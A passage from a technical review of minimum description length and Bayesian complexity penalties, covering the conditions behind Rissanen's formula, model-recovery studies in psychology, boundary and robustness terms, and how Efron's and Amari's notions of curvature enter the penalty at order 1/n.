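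An arbitrarily small change in the covariate therefore doubles the length. The exact NML sum C also jumps, from 2 when the second covariate is exactly zero to 3 when it is tiny. It is 2.5 when the covariates are equal. The model cannot fit the second label when the second covariate is zero, but when it is tiny, the model can fit both labels perfectly if they agree and can still fit the first if they disagree.

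Dowty concludes that a criterion based on volume will prefer sparse designs, in which many entries of the table of covariates are exactly zero, to designs with many small entries. For large n, and for covariates that behave like independent random draws, he approximates the price as

(q/2) log(π/2) + ½ log (n − n₀ choose q),

where n₀ is the number of cases whose covariates are all zero. With 100 cases and two covariates, the price is 4.71 nats if no case is all zeros and 4.01 if half of them are. AIC and BIC charge the same in both situations. The effect resembles the lasso, a method that favours weights of exactly zero, although Dowty's criterion rewards zeros in the covariates instead. He tried it on one simulated image-processing problem, as a proof of principle, and found the results promising. The price is also tied to the particular inputs in the training set, so it describes flexibility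 on those cases and not on new ones.

### Conditions for the formula

Rissanen's formula and its Bayesian counterpart require the same conditions. Lanterman warns that users often apply such formulas without checking these conditions. *Exact Schur-Sylvester Dimensionality Reductions for Non-Smooth Stochastic Complexity and Manifold Sampling* (2026) lists three: the sample grows while the dimension stays fixed, the fitted parameters lie strictly inside a smooth parameter space, and the Fisher matrix is continuous and positive definite. Mera and colleagues also require the model to be identifiable, meaning that different parameters give different distributions.

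The derivation needs each of these conditions. If two distant parameter settings fit equally well, the integrand of the evidence has two peaks instead of one. If the optimum lies on the edge of the parameter space, the edge cuts off part of the peak, as happens when a coin lands heads in all 100 tosses. If the Fisher matrix is singular, the peak is flat in some direction and no Gaussian approximates it.

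The volume must also be finite. A Gaussian family with a fixed width and an unrestricted mean has infinite Fisher length, and the NML distribution does not exist because C is infinite. *Bayesian Properties of Normalized Maximum Likelihood and its Fast Computation* (2014) notes that the minimax regret is also infinite in this case. According to Grünwald and Roos, this happens for almost every parametric family with unbounded outcomes. A statistician can restrict the range of the parameters, but the complexity penalty then depends on where the range ends.

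The requirement that n be large relative to d is the hardest to meet with modern models. For a die with 100 faces thrown 100 times, Rissanen's formula gives a penalty of about 50 nats. In 2012 Wojciech Szpankowski and Marcelo Weinberger derived an approximation for cases where the number of faces grows in proportion to the number of throws, and it gives about 82 nats. In such cases the penalty grows in proportion to n instead of log n, so the average penalty per observation does not shrink as n grows.

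## Tests of the dimension and volume penalties

Model recovery is one way to test a complexity penalty. An experimenter generates artificial data from a known family, fits several families to the data, and counts how often a criterion selects the original one. Several early tests of Rissanen's formula came from mathematical psychology, where competing theories of perception or memory are often expressed as different equations with the same number of parameters.

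### Families with equal parameter counts

Two laws of psychophysics relate the physical intensity x of a stimulus, such as a light, to the strength y of the sensation. Fechner's law is y = a ln(x + b) + Z and Stevens's law is y = a xᵇ + Z, where Z is Gaussian noise. Each has two parameters, so AIC and BIC penalise them equally and select whichever fits better. In a 2000 study, In Jae Myung, Vijay Balasubramanian and Mark Pitt generated many samples of four observations from Fechner's law, with fixed parameter values, and fitted both laws to each sample. Stevens's law fitted better in 67% of the samples, according to *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*. AIC and BIC would therefore have found the true family in only about a third. MDL gives Stevens's law a much larger complexity, which counteracts its advantage in fit.

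A case with two stimuli shows why the volumes differ. Suppose the intensities are 2 and 8, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the average responses lie between 0 and 10. The Fisher volume of each family is then the area it covers in the plane of the two average responses. Under Fechner's law with b ≥ 0, the average response to the stronger stimulus is between 1 and 3 times the average response to the weaker one, and the area is 33.3. Under Stevens's law with b between 0 and 3, the ratio can reach 64 and the area is 49.2. If b cannot exceed 1, the area for Stevens's law falls to 37.5, so the volume depends on the allowed range of b here too.

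*The Use of MDL to Select among Computational Models of Cognition*, a companion paper by Myung, Pitt and colleagues from the same year, compares two further pairs of models. The first pair describes how people combine two sources of information, such as a sound and an image, when they assign a stimulus to a category. Each level of the sound has a parameter θ between 0 and 1, and each level of the image has a parameter λ in the same range. In the linear integration model (LIM), the probability of choosing the category is (θ + λ)/2. In the fuzzy logical model of perception (FLMP), it is θλ / (θλ + (1 − θ)(1 − λ)). If θ = 0.99 and λ = 0.5, the probability is 0.745 under LIM and 0.99 under FLMP. One extreme parameter can therefore bring the FLMP probability close to 0 or 1, and FLMP can produce many more patterns of responses than LIM.

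The second pair describes how people learn categories. The generalised context model (GCM) compares a new item with every stored example of a category, while the prototype model (PRT) compares it with a single typical item. The table shows how often each criterion selected the family that generated the data.

| Data generated by | Sample size | AIC or BIC | MDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLMP | 20 | 100% | 89% |
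| LIM | 20 | 49% | 100% |
| FLMP | 150 | 100% | 100% |
| LIM | 150 | 83% | 100% |
| GCM | 20 | 98% | 96% |
| PRT | 20 | 85% | 93% |
| GCM | 150 | 99% | 99% |
| PRT | 150 | 99% | 99% |

The penalty for FLMP is 8.74 nats larger than for LIM, which means that FLMP contains about 6,200 distinguishable distributions for each one in LIM. This difference corrected the bias towards FLMP at both sample sizes, but it also caused some errors in the other direction. With 20 observations, FLMP fitted its own data better than LIM by less than 8.74 nats in 11% of the simulations. For GCM and PRT the difference in penalty is 0.60 nats, a factor of 1.8, and MDL had little bias to correct. The penalty also matters less in larger samples, because the difference in fit grows larger than the difference in penalty.

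A criterion that recovers the true family can predict worse than one that chooses a false family. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.55 and a statistician has seen ten tosses. The true family contains all coins, but the fair coin alone predicts better. The expected excess loss on the next toss is 0.005 nats for the fair coin and 0.048 nats for the Jeffreys average over all coins. A criterion that always recovered the true family would have about ten times the excess loss of one that always chose the fair coin. Myung and colleagues describe generalisation to new samples as the goal of model selection, but their tables report recovery rates, not losses on new data.

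### Nested families in small samples

Rissanen's formula can fail when the model families differ in dimension. Navarro (2004), in *A Note on the Applied Use of MDL Approximations*, found an example in research on forgetting. In a typical experiment, participants see a list of words and try to recall them after various delays. The exponential model sets the probability of recall after a delay t to a exp(−bt). Wickelgren's strength-resistance model sets it to a exp(−b tʷ). Delays run from 0 to 1, a and w lie between 0 and 1, and b lies between 0 and 100. The two equations are identical when w = 1, so the exponential family is nested inside the strength-resistance family.

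For an experiment with eight evenly spaced delays, Navarro estimated a Fisher volume of 8.0817 for the exponential family and 0.4426 for the strength-resistance family. The two penalties are equal when

ln(n/2π) + ln 8.0817 = (3/2) ln(n/2π) + ln 0.4426,

which gives n = 2π · (8.0817/0.4426)² ≈ 2,095. Navarro reports that the formula assigns the larger family the higher penalty only from n = 2,096. At n = 100 the penalties are 4.86 nats for the exponential family and 3.34 nats for the larger family that contains it.

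This mistake cannot occur with the exact sum C, because adding distributions to a family cannot reduce C. Below 2,096 observations, however, the formula selects the strength-resistance model for any data, because that model always fits at least as well and has the lower penalty. Navarro and colleagues had collected 77 data sets on forgetting, all with fewer observations than this.

Navarro traces the error to the shape of the larger family. The formula's penalty is the logarithm of a ratio, the volume of the whole family divided by that of the ellipsoid of members that fit the data well. The ellipsoid's volume is about (2π/n)^(d/2), and the calculation assumes that the ellipsoid lies inside the family. Adding w extends the exponential family only slightly in a new direction, so the ellipsoid sticks out on both sides, "like a marble embedded in a sheet of paper".

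Navarro constructed a data set to show that the robustness term cannot always correct the error. Suppose participants recall 8, 4, 2 and 1 words at four evenly spaced delays, with 16 trials at each. Both models fit these numbers perfectly with a = 1 and b = ln 16, and with w = 1 in the larger model. The observed and expected information then agree, so the robustness term is zero. The ellipsoid has a volume of 0.25, even though the whole strength-resistance family has a volume of only about 0.07.

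Navarro advises users to check that the ellipsoid is smaller than the family before applying the formula, and warns that passing the check does not guarantee a good approximation. In the eight-delay example, the strength-resistance family passes the check from n = 11, but the ranking stays wrong for about another 2,000 observations.

Heck, Moshagen and Erdfelder (2014), in *Model selection by minimum description length*, generalised the calculation. If family 2 has more parameters than family 1, the formula's two penalties are equal at

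n′ = 2π (V₁/V₂)^(2/(d₂ − d₁)),

where V₁ and V₂ are the volumes and d₁ and d₂ the dimensions. For smaller samples the formula treats family 2 as the simpler one. Comparing the fair coin alone, with V₁ = 1, and the family of all coins, with V₂ = π, gives n′ = 0.64, so the ranking is right from the first toss. When two families have the same dimension, their penalties differ by a constant and no reversal can occur. The comparisons by Myung and colleagues therefore avoided the problem.

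Heck and colleagues calculated n′ for multinomial processing tree models, which treat each response as the outcome of a sequence of hidden steps with unknown probabilities. In one example, about memory for where a word came from, they compared a five-parameter model with a four-parameter version nested inside it. For this pair, n′ is 292 if half the test items are new and 1,393 if only 5% are. Researchers had used these models to analyse a 1985 study of patients, but it had only 240 observations per group, so the formula would always select the five-parameter model. In a model of how people remember who said what in a discussion, n′ is at least 2,568, while three published experiments had 1,920 observations each.

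Their third example compares two strategies for choosing between options, each modelled as a family of distributions, and neither family contains the other. The families are small enough to compute the exact sum C for up to 150 choices, and C ranks the two strategies in the same order throughout. The formula's ranking reverses at n′ = 80. The formula is accurate for one strategy but underestimates the complexity of the other, even at 150 choices. Above n′, it therefore ranks the strategies correctly but may still get the size of the penalty wrong. Researchers sometimes classify a participant's strategy from as few as 15 choices, well below n′.

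*On Model Selection, Bayesian Networks, and the Fisher Information Integral* reports a similar problem outside psychology, in Bayesian networks, which describe many variables through their direct dependencies. The paper finds that the volume term outweighs the rest of the formula unless the sample size exceeds the number of parameters. Because the term grows quickly in absolute value as networks become more complex, the formula favours complex networks unless the sample is extremely large.

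### A penalty at the edge of the family

In Navarro's constructed data set, the best-fitting value w = 1 lies on the edge of the strength-resistance family. Rissanen's formula does not cover such cases, as *Theory as data compression* (2026) notes when it recommends the formula for comparing theories. *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making* (Piasini, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives an additional term for fits on the edge.

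They start from the same Laplace approximation of the Bayesian evidence as Balasubramanian, in which an edge cuts off part of the Gaussian peak. The log-likelihood may also have a slope at the edge, because the data would be better described by distributions that the family does not contain. In one dimension, let γ be the slope of the average log loss going inwards from the best fit and h its second derivative. For a single straight edge, the integral gives the penalty

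B = ln 2 − s² − ln erfc(s − m), with s = γ √(n/2h) and m = r √(nh/2),

where r is the distance in the parameter from the best fit to the edge, and erfc(z) is twice the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance ½ exceeds z. At most one of s and m is above zero, since a best fit inside the family has no slope and a best fit on the edge has no distance to it.

Far inside the family, B is zero and the earlier formula applies. On the edge with zero slope, half the peak is missing and B = ln 2 = 0.69 nats. With a steep slope, B is approximately ½ ln(2πn) + ln(γ/√h), which grows as ½ ln n, like the penalty for one more parameter. The extra penalty arises because a family that ends near the data has fewer members close to the data.

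The new term explains why the regret under the Jeffreys prior after 100 heads in 100 tosses is 2.88 nats rather than the 2.53 given by Rissanen's formula. With Fisher length as the parameter, the slope of the log loss at the edge is zero, so B adds 0.69. The second derivative there is half the Fisher information, so the robustness term adds ½ ln ½ = −0.35. The corrected total is 2.87.

### People and networks choosing between shapes

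Piasini and colleagues used the extended formula to measure how strongly people penalise complexity. On each trial, each participant saw ten red dots and two shapes, one in the upper half of the screen and one in the lower. The computer had chosen one of the shapes at random, picked a point on it, and drawn the dots from a two-dimensional Gaussian centred there. Participants had to say which shape the dots came from. The instructions described the dots as seeds from a flower in one of two flower beds.

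Each shape is a parametric family whose parameter is the position of the centre along the shape. Since the noise has a known, fixed width, the Fisher length of a shape is its ordinary length divided by that width. The researchers made four versions of the task, each aimed at one term of the formula:

- To test dimension, they paired a single point with a line one noise width long. The formula's dimension penalty for the line is ½ ln(10/2π) = 0.23 nats.
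- For volume, the two lines had lengths of 1 and 3 noise widths, a difference of ln 3 = 1.10 nats.
- The boundary version paired a horizontal line with a vertical line of the same length, one end of which pointed towards the horizontal line. If the centre of the dots is halfway between the two, the boundary term is 1.62 nats for the vertical line and about 0.06 nats for each end of the horizontal one.
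- The robustness version used two curves of equal length, one bending around the region between them and the other bending away from it.

The 202 participants were divided among the four versions, 50 or 52 in each. Each participant completed 500 trials and received feedback only after every 100. The researchers kept only participants who scored above a preset accuracy (60% for the robustness version, 70% for the others), so the results describe people who could do the task reasonably well.

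A logistic regression then estimated how strongly each term of the formula influenced a participant's choices. The researchers divided each coefficient by the coefficient for goodness of fit. The ratio is 0 if the participant ignored the term and 1 if the participant weighed it as an ideal Bayesian observer would. They later repeated the experiment with 201 new participants, who only had to say which shape was closest to the centre of the dots, a question whose correct answer involves no complexity penalty. The table gives the population estimates and their standard deviations.

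| Term | Which shape produced the dots? | Which shape is closest? |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension | 4.66 ± 0.96 | 2.29 ± 0.41 |
| Boundary | 1.12 ± 0.10 | 0.89 ± 0.10 |
| Volume | 0.23 ± 0.12 | 0.19 ± 0.08 |
| Robustness | 2.21 ± 0.12 | 2.27 ± 0.15 |

The largest coefficient, a sensitivity of 4.66 to dimension, multiplies a penalty of only 0.23 nats. The product is 1.1 nats, as if participants required odds of about 3 to 1 before choosing the line over the point at equal distance, ignoring the effect of the line's ends. For volume, a sensitivity of 0.23 times a penalty of 1.10 nats gives only 0.25 nats. The preregistered test of whether volume had any effect was inconclusive.

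Participants whose sensitivity was closer to 1 tended to answer more accurately. The rank correlation between accuracy and the distance of sensitivity from 1 was −0.69 for dimension and −0.54 for robustness, but only −0.21 for boundary and −0.10 for volume. The researchers designed the task so that an ideal observer who applied the penalties would score only about one percentage point higher than one who always chose the closest shape. This is about five more correct answers over 500 trials, too few for participants to learn the penalties from feedback.

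The researchers trained 50 neural networks on 250,000 simulated trials, giving each network images of the two shapes and the coordinates of the dots. Networks trained to identify the source of the dots came close to the optimal sensitivity of 1 for all four terms and were more accurate than the participants. Networks trained to choose the closest shape had sensitivities near zero, whereas people kept the penalties even when the task made them counterproductive.

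These results have limited bearing on generalisation. The researchers drew the two shapes equally often and placed the centres evenly along them, which is the Jeffreys prior for these families. An observer who applies the Bayesian penalties therefore does best by construction. The experiment measures whether people and networks come close to that optimum, but cannot show whether the prior suits data from other sources. The complexity it studies is also that of the shapes on the screen. The experiment did not measure the networks' own Fisher volume or dimension, or relate either to their test loss.

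In the three reviews that eLife published with the paper, the first reviewer doubted that the sensitivities showed a preference for simpler shapes, and pointed out that the study used only four pairs of shapes. The authors replied that a preference is well defined only when the dots are equally far from both shapes, and that participants chose the simpler shape more often in that case. They also noted that the boundary and robustness terms vary from trial to trial even with fixed shapes, but agreed that a wider range of shapes would be worth testing.

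The second reviewer thought people were unlikely to compute the penalties on the fly, particularly the volume, which requires an integral over the whole family. This could explain why participants gave volume so little weight, and the authors had proposed a similar explanation. But they replied that the volume term in this task is just the logarithm of the line's length in noise widths. If participants could judge that by looking at the line, the difficulty of the calculation does not explain why they almost ignored volume.

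## What curvature adds

Rissanen's formula depends on a family's dimension and volume, but not on its shape. The expansion of the razor adds two parts that depend on shape, the robustness term, which stays the same as the sample size n grows, and a group of terms proportional to 1/n. Statisticians often describe both as effects of curvature, but they use that word for several properties, which affect the penalty and the test loss in different ways.

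### Kinds of curvature

Intrinsic curvature affects distances and angles within the manifold. It is positive for the three-sided dice and negative for the Gaussian family. A flat sheet of paper has none, and rolling it into a cylinder creates none, because distances along the paper stay the same. A one-parameter family such as the coin also has none, since the only distance within a line is the length along it.

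Extrinsic curvature is the bending of a manifold within a larger space. The lecture slides *Information Geometry* give the cylinder as an example of a surface with extrinsic but no intrinsic curvature. Extrinsic curvature depends on the larger space, and different authors embed the same family of distributions in different spaces.

Parameter-effects curvature is the unevenness of the coordinate grid on the manifold. Douglas Bates and Donald Watts introduced it in 1980 for nonlinear regression. In the coin family, moving the log-odds from 0 to 1 covers a Fisher length of 0.48, but moving it from 4 to 5 covers only 0.11. Using Fisher length as the parameter removes the unevenness. According to the slides, parameter-effects curvature is usually much larger than the other two kinds.

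In work on neural networks, "curvature" often means sharpness, or how steeply the training loss rises around a trained model. Sharpness is a property of the loss at one point and changes with the parameters.

Statistical curvature is Bradley Efron's name for a particular extrinsic curvature. In differential geometry, the term can also mean an average of two intrinsic curvature tensors, as in Siddiqui and Chen's *Solitons on Statistical Manifolds and Their Submanifolds* (2026).

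### Efron's statistical curvature

A one-parameter exponential family is a set of distributions with log p(x; θ) = c(x) + θ T(x) − ψ(θ), where T is a sufficient statistic and θ is the natural parameter. For the coin, T counts heads and θ is the log-odds. *Defining the Curvature of a Statistical Problem* (Efron, 1975) treats these families as straight lines through the space of all distributions and measures how far any other one-parameter family departs from them.

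Let ℓ be the log-probability of one observation. In an exponential family, the second derivative ℓ″ with respect to θ is −ψ″(θ), whatever the observation. In other families it varies with the data. Efron's curvature γ measures the part of this variation that the score ℓ′ does not account for:

γ² = [ Var(ℓ″) − Cov(ℓ′, ℓ″)² / Var(ℓ′) ] / i²,

where i = Var(ℓ′) is the Fisher information. Subtracting the covariance term makes γ independent of the choice of parameter.

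In a simple curved family, each observation is a point in the plane drawn from a Gaussian with unit variance in every direction. The mean lies on a circle of radius r around the origin, and its angle φ is the only parameter. Efron (1978) notes in *The Geometry of Exponential Families* that Gaussians differing only in their means have ordinary Euclidean geometry, so Fisher distances between them are distances in the plane. The score is r times the noise along the circle, so i = r². The second derivative is −r² minus r times the outward noise. The two noise components are independent, so γ² = r²/r⁴ and γ = 1/r, which is the ordinary curvature of the circle.

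Curvature has a cost because one number no longer summarises the data. In an exponential family the maximum-likelihood estimate is a sufficient statistic, but in a curved family it loses some information. Kumagai and Inagaki, in *尤度関数の因子分解と微分構造*, a paper on factorising the likelihood, write Efron's result as

n i − i(θ̂) → i γ² as n → ∞,

where i(θ̂) is the Fisher information in the estimate. The loss is worth γ² observations, however large the sample.

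In the circle example, the estimate φ̂ is the direction of the sample mean, so it leaves out R, the distance of the sample mean from the origin. The score of the whole sample at the true angle is n r R sin(φ̂ − φ), which depends on R, and R has a variance of about 1/n. The information lost is the variance of the score given φ̂, averaged over φ̂. This is n²r² · (1/n) · E[sin²(φ̂ − φ)], and since φ̂ has a variance of about 1/(nr²), the result is 1. One observation has information r², so the loss is equivalent to 1/r² observations, or a quarter of an observation for r = 2 and four observations for r = 0.5. Keeping R as well as φ̂ recovers all the lost information.

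Curvature also increases the variance of the estimate. For the circle, expanding the angle of the sample mean gives

Var(φ̂) ≈ (1/(nr²)) (1 + γ²/n),

which exceeds the Cramér-Rao bound by 2.5% for r = 2 and n = 10. Krishnan (2025), in *Improving Cramér–Rao Bound And Its Variants*, summarises Efron's general result in the same way: the squared curvature enters the variance at order 1/n². Krishnan also repeats an objection by Jim Reeds, who pointed out that Efron's result concerns the coefficients of an expansion and is not a bound on the variance itself. To obtain bounds that hold at a fixed sample size, Krishnan embeds the family in the space of square roots of densities and uses its bending there.

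Amir and Ghosh (2026), in *On Higher-Order Geometric Refinements of Classical Covariance Asymptotics*, use the same embedding for families with several parameters. They split the 1/n² correction into an intrinsic part, which is zero in one dimension, an extrinsic part, and a remainder that the shape of the embedded family does not determine. They also state that the whole correction vanishes in full exponential families and does not depend on the choice of parameters. The coin shows that these claims cannot hold for every parameter. The share of heads has variance exactly p(1−p)/n, but for a fair coin the estimate of p² has variance 1/(4n) + 1/(8n²) to order 1/n². The Cramér-Rao formula gives only the first term. Shun-ichi Amari's 1982 formula includes a separate term for this effect of the parametrisation.

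The effect on prediction is small when the family contains the truth. The expected excess test loss of the fitted circle model is

1/(2n) + 3/(8n²r²),

so the curvature adds less than 2% to the usual d/(2n) when r = 2 and n = 10. Another of Amari's examples is a measurement whose standard deviation is a fixed fraction a of the quantity u being measured, so that the data come from a Gaussian with mean u and standard deviation au. Its squared curvature is 2a⁴/(1 + 2a²)³, which is never more than 2/27. The maximum-likelihood estimate therefore never loses more than about a thirteenth of one observation.

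### Amari's connections

The Gaussian family is an exponential family, so it has zero curvature by Efron's definition. With the Fisher metric, however, it is a hyperbolic plane, which is curved. The two definitions of curvature use different rules for which paths count as straight.

To compare directions at two points of a curved space, a geometer needs a rule for carrying a direction from each point to the next. Such a rule is a connection. A path is straight under a connection, and is called a geodesic, if it keeps the same direction when carried along itself. Chentsov defined a family of connections, one for each value of a number α, and proved that they are the only ones that respect sufficient statistics in models with finitely many outcomes. Amari (1982), in *Differential Geometry of Curved Exponential Families*, used these α-connections to describe estimation. Three values of α matter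 most:

- With α = 0, the connection comes from the Fisher metric, and its geodesics are the shortest paths.
- With α = 1, the exponential connection, the geodesics of an exponential family are straight lines in the natural parameters.
- With α = −1, the mixture connection, they are straight lines in the expected values of the sufficient statistics.

The geodesic midpoint between two Gaussians with variance 1 and means 0 and 4 has mean 2, but its variance is 1 under the exponential connection, 3 under the Fisher metric and 5 under the mixture connection. The mixture midpoint averages the expected values of the sufficient statistics x and x². These are 0 and 1 for one Gaussian and 4 and 17 for the other, so the averages are 2 and 9, and the variance is 9 − 2² = 5.

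A set of coefficients defines each connection: they give the change in a direction's components from one point to the next. A space is flat under a connection if, around each point, some choice of coordinates makes all the coefficients zero. The geodesics are then straight lines in those coordinates. The coefficients of the α-connection are

Γᵢⱼₖ = E[ ∂ᵢ∂ⱼℓ · ∂ₖℓ ] + ((1 − α)/2) E[ ∂ᵢℓ · ∂ⱼℓ · ∂ₖℓ ].

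In the natural parameters of an exponential family, the second derivatives of ℓ do not depend on the data, so they factor out of the first expectation, which is zero because the score has mean zero. The second term vanishes when α = 1, so all the coefficients are then zero and the family is flat under the exponential connection. In the expected-value coordinates, the coefficients vanish when α = −1, so the family is also flat under the mixture connection. Amari calls this relation between the two connections a duality.

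For other values of α, the curvature of an exponential family is proportional to 1 − α². For the Gaussian family it is −½ at α = 0, where the geometry is hyperbolic, and 0 at α = 1 and α = −1. Amari writes that he noticed the negative curvature in 1959 but did not publish it. These values are consistent because carrying a direction under the exponential or mixture connection can change its Fisher length, so flatness under those connections does not make the Fisher distances Euclidean.

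Efron's curvature measures bending under the exponential connection, within a larger exponential family that contains the curved one. Amari generalised the information loss to several parameters and to other estimators. An estimator groups together the data points that lead to the same estimate. It attains the Cramér-Rao bound to first order exactly when each of these sets meets the family at a right angle. The information loss of such an estimator is the sum of two non-negative terms. One comes from the exponential curvature of the family, and no choice of estimator can reduce it. The other comes from the mixture curvature of the sets, and it is zero for maximum likelihood. On the circle, the sets for maximum likelihood are the rays from the origin, which are straight and cross the circle at right angles. An estimator whose sets bend away from the rays can still be efficient to first order,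 but it loses more information.

### Bending towards or away from the truth

The robustness term in the razor, ½ log(det H / det G), compares the second derivatives H of the KL divergence from the truth with the Fisher matrix G, both at the member closest to the truth. In Balasubramanian's interpretation, the volume of members nearly as good as this one is proportional to 1/√det H, and the volume of members that the data cannot distinguish from it is proportional to 1/√det G. The term therefore lowers the penalty when many distinguishable members lie close to the truth.

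Gaussians with unit variance and mean m(θ) show how this depends on curvature. If the true mean is μ, the KL divergence is ½|m(θ) − μ|², and

Hᵢⱼ = Gᵢⱼ − (μ − m) · ∂ᵢ∂ⱼm.

At the closest member, μ − m is perpendicular to the family, so only the perpendicular part of ∂ᵢ∂ⱼm, the extrinsic curvature, matters. The parameter-effects curvature, which runs along the family, has no effect. The robustness term is zero whenever the family contains the truth, even if the family is curved.

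Suppose the true mean is at distance ρ from the centre of the circle model. The divergence from the truth to the member at angle φ is ½(r² + ρ² − 2rρ cos φ), if we measure φ from the direction of the true mean. Its second derivative at φ = 0 is H = rρ, and G = r², so the robustness term is

½ log(ρ/r).

For r = 2 and ρ = 1, this term is −0.35 nats. The circle bends around the truth, so members on both sides of the best one stay close to the truth. If the truth is outside the circle at ρ = 3, the best member has the same divergence of 0.5, but the circle bends away from the truth and the term is +0.20. The difference of 0.55 nats does not shrink with more data. The experiment on human choices used curved shapes to test this effect.

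A difference of this size affects comparisons between families of similar accuracy. Suppose we compare the circle of radius 2, with the truth at ρ = 1, to a straight segment of the same length that passes 1% closer to the truth. The segment loses 0.00995 nats less per observation, but the circle's advantage of 0.35 nats keeps it ahead for about the first 35 observations.

At ρ = 0 the formula breaks down, because H is zero and the logarithm is minus infinity. Every member of the circle is then equally far from the truth, so the exact razor has no complexity penalty. The centre also limits estimation, because the member directly across it from the sample mean has a score of zero but is the worst fit instead of the best. Efron (2018), in *Curvature and inference for maximum likelihood estimates*, describes this boundary for general curved families as the edge of a "region of stability". The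 candidate estimate is a local maximum of the likelihood only inside this region. Bending can also create several local maxima in less regular shapes, such as an ellipse, where two points can be locally closest to the same sample mean.

Because the true distribution is unknown in practice, statisticians replace H with the observed information, which is rR for the circle. When the family contains the true distribution, R approaches r as n grows and the estimated robustness term tends to zero. The term's typical size is then γ/(2√n), or 0.025 nats for r = 2 and n = 100. A term that stays large as the data accumulate suggests that the family does not contain the true distribution.

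The robustness term and the test loss of a fitted model move in opposite directions here as ρ changes. When ρ is small, the divergence is flat around the best member, so an error in the angle adds little to the test loss. But a sample mean near the centre gives a poor estimate of the angle, with variance about 1/(nρ²). Multiplying this variance by half of H gives an expected excess test loss of r/(2nρ) over the best member.

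| Distance of truth from centre (r = 2) | Divergence of best member | Robustness term | Excess test loss of fitted member |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 1 | 0.5 | −0.35 | 1/n |
| ρ = 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/(2n) |
| ρ = 3 | 0.5 | +0.20 | 1/(3n) |

In Balasubramanian's argument, sensitivity to the parameters counts against a family. But on the circle, sensitivity also lets the data determine the parameter more precisely, and this effect is larger. The generalisation gap is r/(ρn), twice the excess test loss. AIC assumes a gap of 1/n, which is half the true value at ρ = 1 and 1.5 times the true value at ρ = 3.

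The conflict concerns predictions from a single fitted member. A forecaster who averages the members under the Jeffreys prior has an excess test loss of about 1/(2n) in all three rows, because the average lies outside the family and can make up for part of the misfit. For this forecaster, the robustness term adds a fixed amount to the cumulative loss, as the volume term does, and doesn't change the excess test loss at order 1/n.

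### Intrinsic curvature at order 1/n

Intrinsic curvature affects the penalty through the volume near the best member. A small cap on a sphere has less area than a flat disc of the same radius. In coordinates that measure distance along geodesics from the best member, the volume element is

√det g ≈ 1 − (1/6) Σ Rᵢⱼ xᵢxⱼ,

where Rᵢⱼ is the Ricci tensor, a summary of the intrinsic curvature in each direction. The evidence for a family averages this volume over a Gaussian peak with covariance (nG)⁻¹. The average is 1 − R/(6n), where R is the scalar curvature, which for a surface is twice the usual curvature. Positive curvature therefore reduces the evidence, and the penalty increases by R/(6n).

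Mera and colleagues obtain the same term with the opposite sign. They give the penalty under the Jeffreys prior as

(d/2) log(n/2π) + log V + ½ log(det Ĝ / det G) − R/(6n),

where Ĝ is the observed information matrix. The sign changes between two of their theorems. In their version of Laplace's method, the integral contains the factor 1 + tr(Hess(f)⁻¹ Ric)/(6n), where Ric is the Ricci tensor and f is the function being maximised, here the average log-likelihood. At a maximum, the second derivatives of f are negative, so Hess(f) = −Ĝ and the factor is 1 − tr(Ĝ⁻¹ Ric)/(6n), in agreement with the argument from the volume element. When they apply the result to statistical models, they substitute Ĝ for Hess(f) without the minus sign. The last term should be +R/(6n).

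The formula also omits other terms of order 1/n. The proof replaces the log-likelihood by its quadratic approximation, but the third and fourth derivatives contribute at the same order as the volume element. In one dimension, with Fisher length as the parameter and a best-fitting member that matches the data, their contribution is

(1/n) ( c/8 − 5b²/24 ),

where b and c are the third and fourth derivatives of the KL divergence at that member.

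The coin tests this directly. It has no intrinsic curvature, so the scalar-curvature term is zero. The evidence under the Jeffreys prior is a ratio of gamma functions, and expanding it for an observed share of heads p gives a 1/n term of

(2 + 1/(p(1−p))) / (24n).

This is 0.25/n for p = 0.5 and 0.55/n for p = 0.1, and the formula with b and c gives the same result. For a fair coin, the term comes from the fourth derivative alone. The KL divergence from a fair coin to one at Fisher distance s is −log cos s, which rises faster than ½s², so fewer coins lie within a given divergence of the fair coin than the quadratic approximation predicts.

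In the circle model with the truth on the circle, the divergence is r²(1 − cos(s/r)), which rises more slowly than ½s². The 1/n term is therefore negative, −1/(8nr²), and becomes more negative as the radius r shrinks.

A sphere has intrinsic curvature, so it can be used to check the sign of the curvature term. Suppose the observations are Gaussian with unit variance in three dimensions and the mean lies on a sphere of radius r. If the sample mean is on the sphere, the evidence integral is elementary and the penalty is log(2nr²), apart from an exponentially small remainder. This equals the sum of the dimension and volume terms, so the 1/n term is zero. The scalar curvature is 2/r², so the volume effect adds 1/(3nr²), and the fourth derivatives subtract the same amount. With the sign in the formula of Mera and colleagues, the two would sum to −2/(3nr²) instead of zero.

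The table compares the sign-corrected curvature term with the full coefficient of 1/n for five families. In each case, the best-fitting member matches the data and lies well inside the family.

| Family | Scalar curvature R | R/6 | Full coefficient of 1/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, half heads | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Gaussian mean on a circle, r = 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.03 |
| Gaussian mean on a sphere, r = 2 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0 |
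| Three-sided die, equal counts | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| Zero-mean Gaussians in 10 dimensions, any covariance | −270 | −45 | −95.4 |

The most informative comparison is between the sphere and the die. The die family is an octant of a sphere of radius 2, so the two families have identical distances, angles and intrinsic curvature near the best member. But the 1/n coefficient is 0 for the sphere and 0.83 for the die, so no formula that uses only the Fisher metric near the best member can give both values.

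Mera and colleagues developed their formula for the case in the last row. They use it to choose how many dimensions to keep in principal component analysis, which summarises data by the directions in which they vary most. With ten dimensions and 100 observations, their formula raises the penalty by 0.45 nats, while the exact integral lowers it by about 0.95. Both changes are small compared with the dimension term, which is 76 nats for the 55 parameters of the covariance matrix.

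Balasubramanian's expansion of the razor includes all the terms of order 1/n. They contain the fourth derivatives of the KL divergence, products of its third derivatives, and derivatives of log det G. He suspects that these terms penalise curvature, but finds it hard to express them as components of the curvature tensor. The sphere and the die illustrate the difficulty, because they have the same curvature tensor. The circle also counts against his suspicion, because its 1/n term falls as the bending increases.

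In the coin family, the failure of Rissanen's formula for coins that almost always land on one side matters more than any of these terms. At n = 100, the 1/n term for a half-heads sample is 0.0025 nats. The exact NML penalty exceeds the formula by about 0.05 nats, twenty times as much, mainly because of this failure. The excess shrinks only as 1/√n.

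## Thin manifolds and small samples

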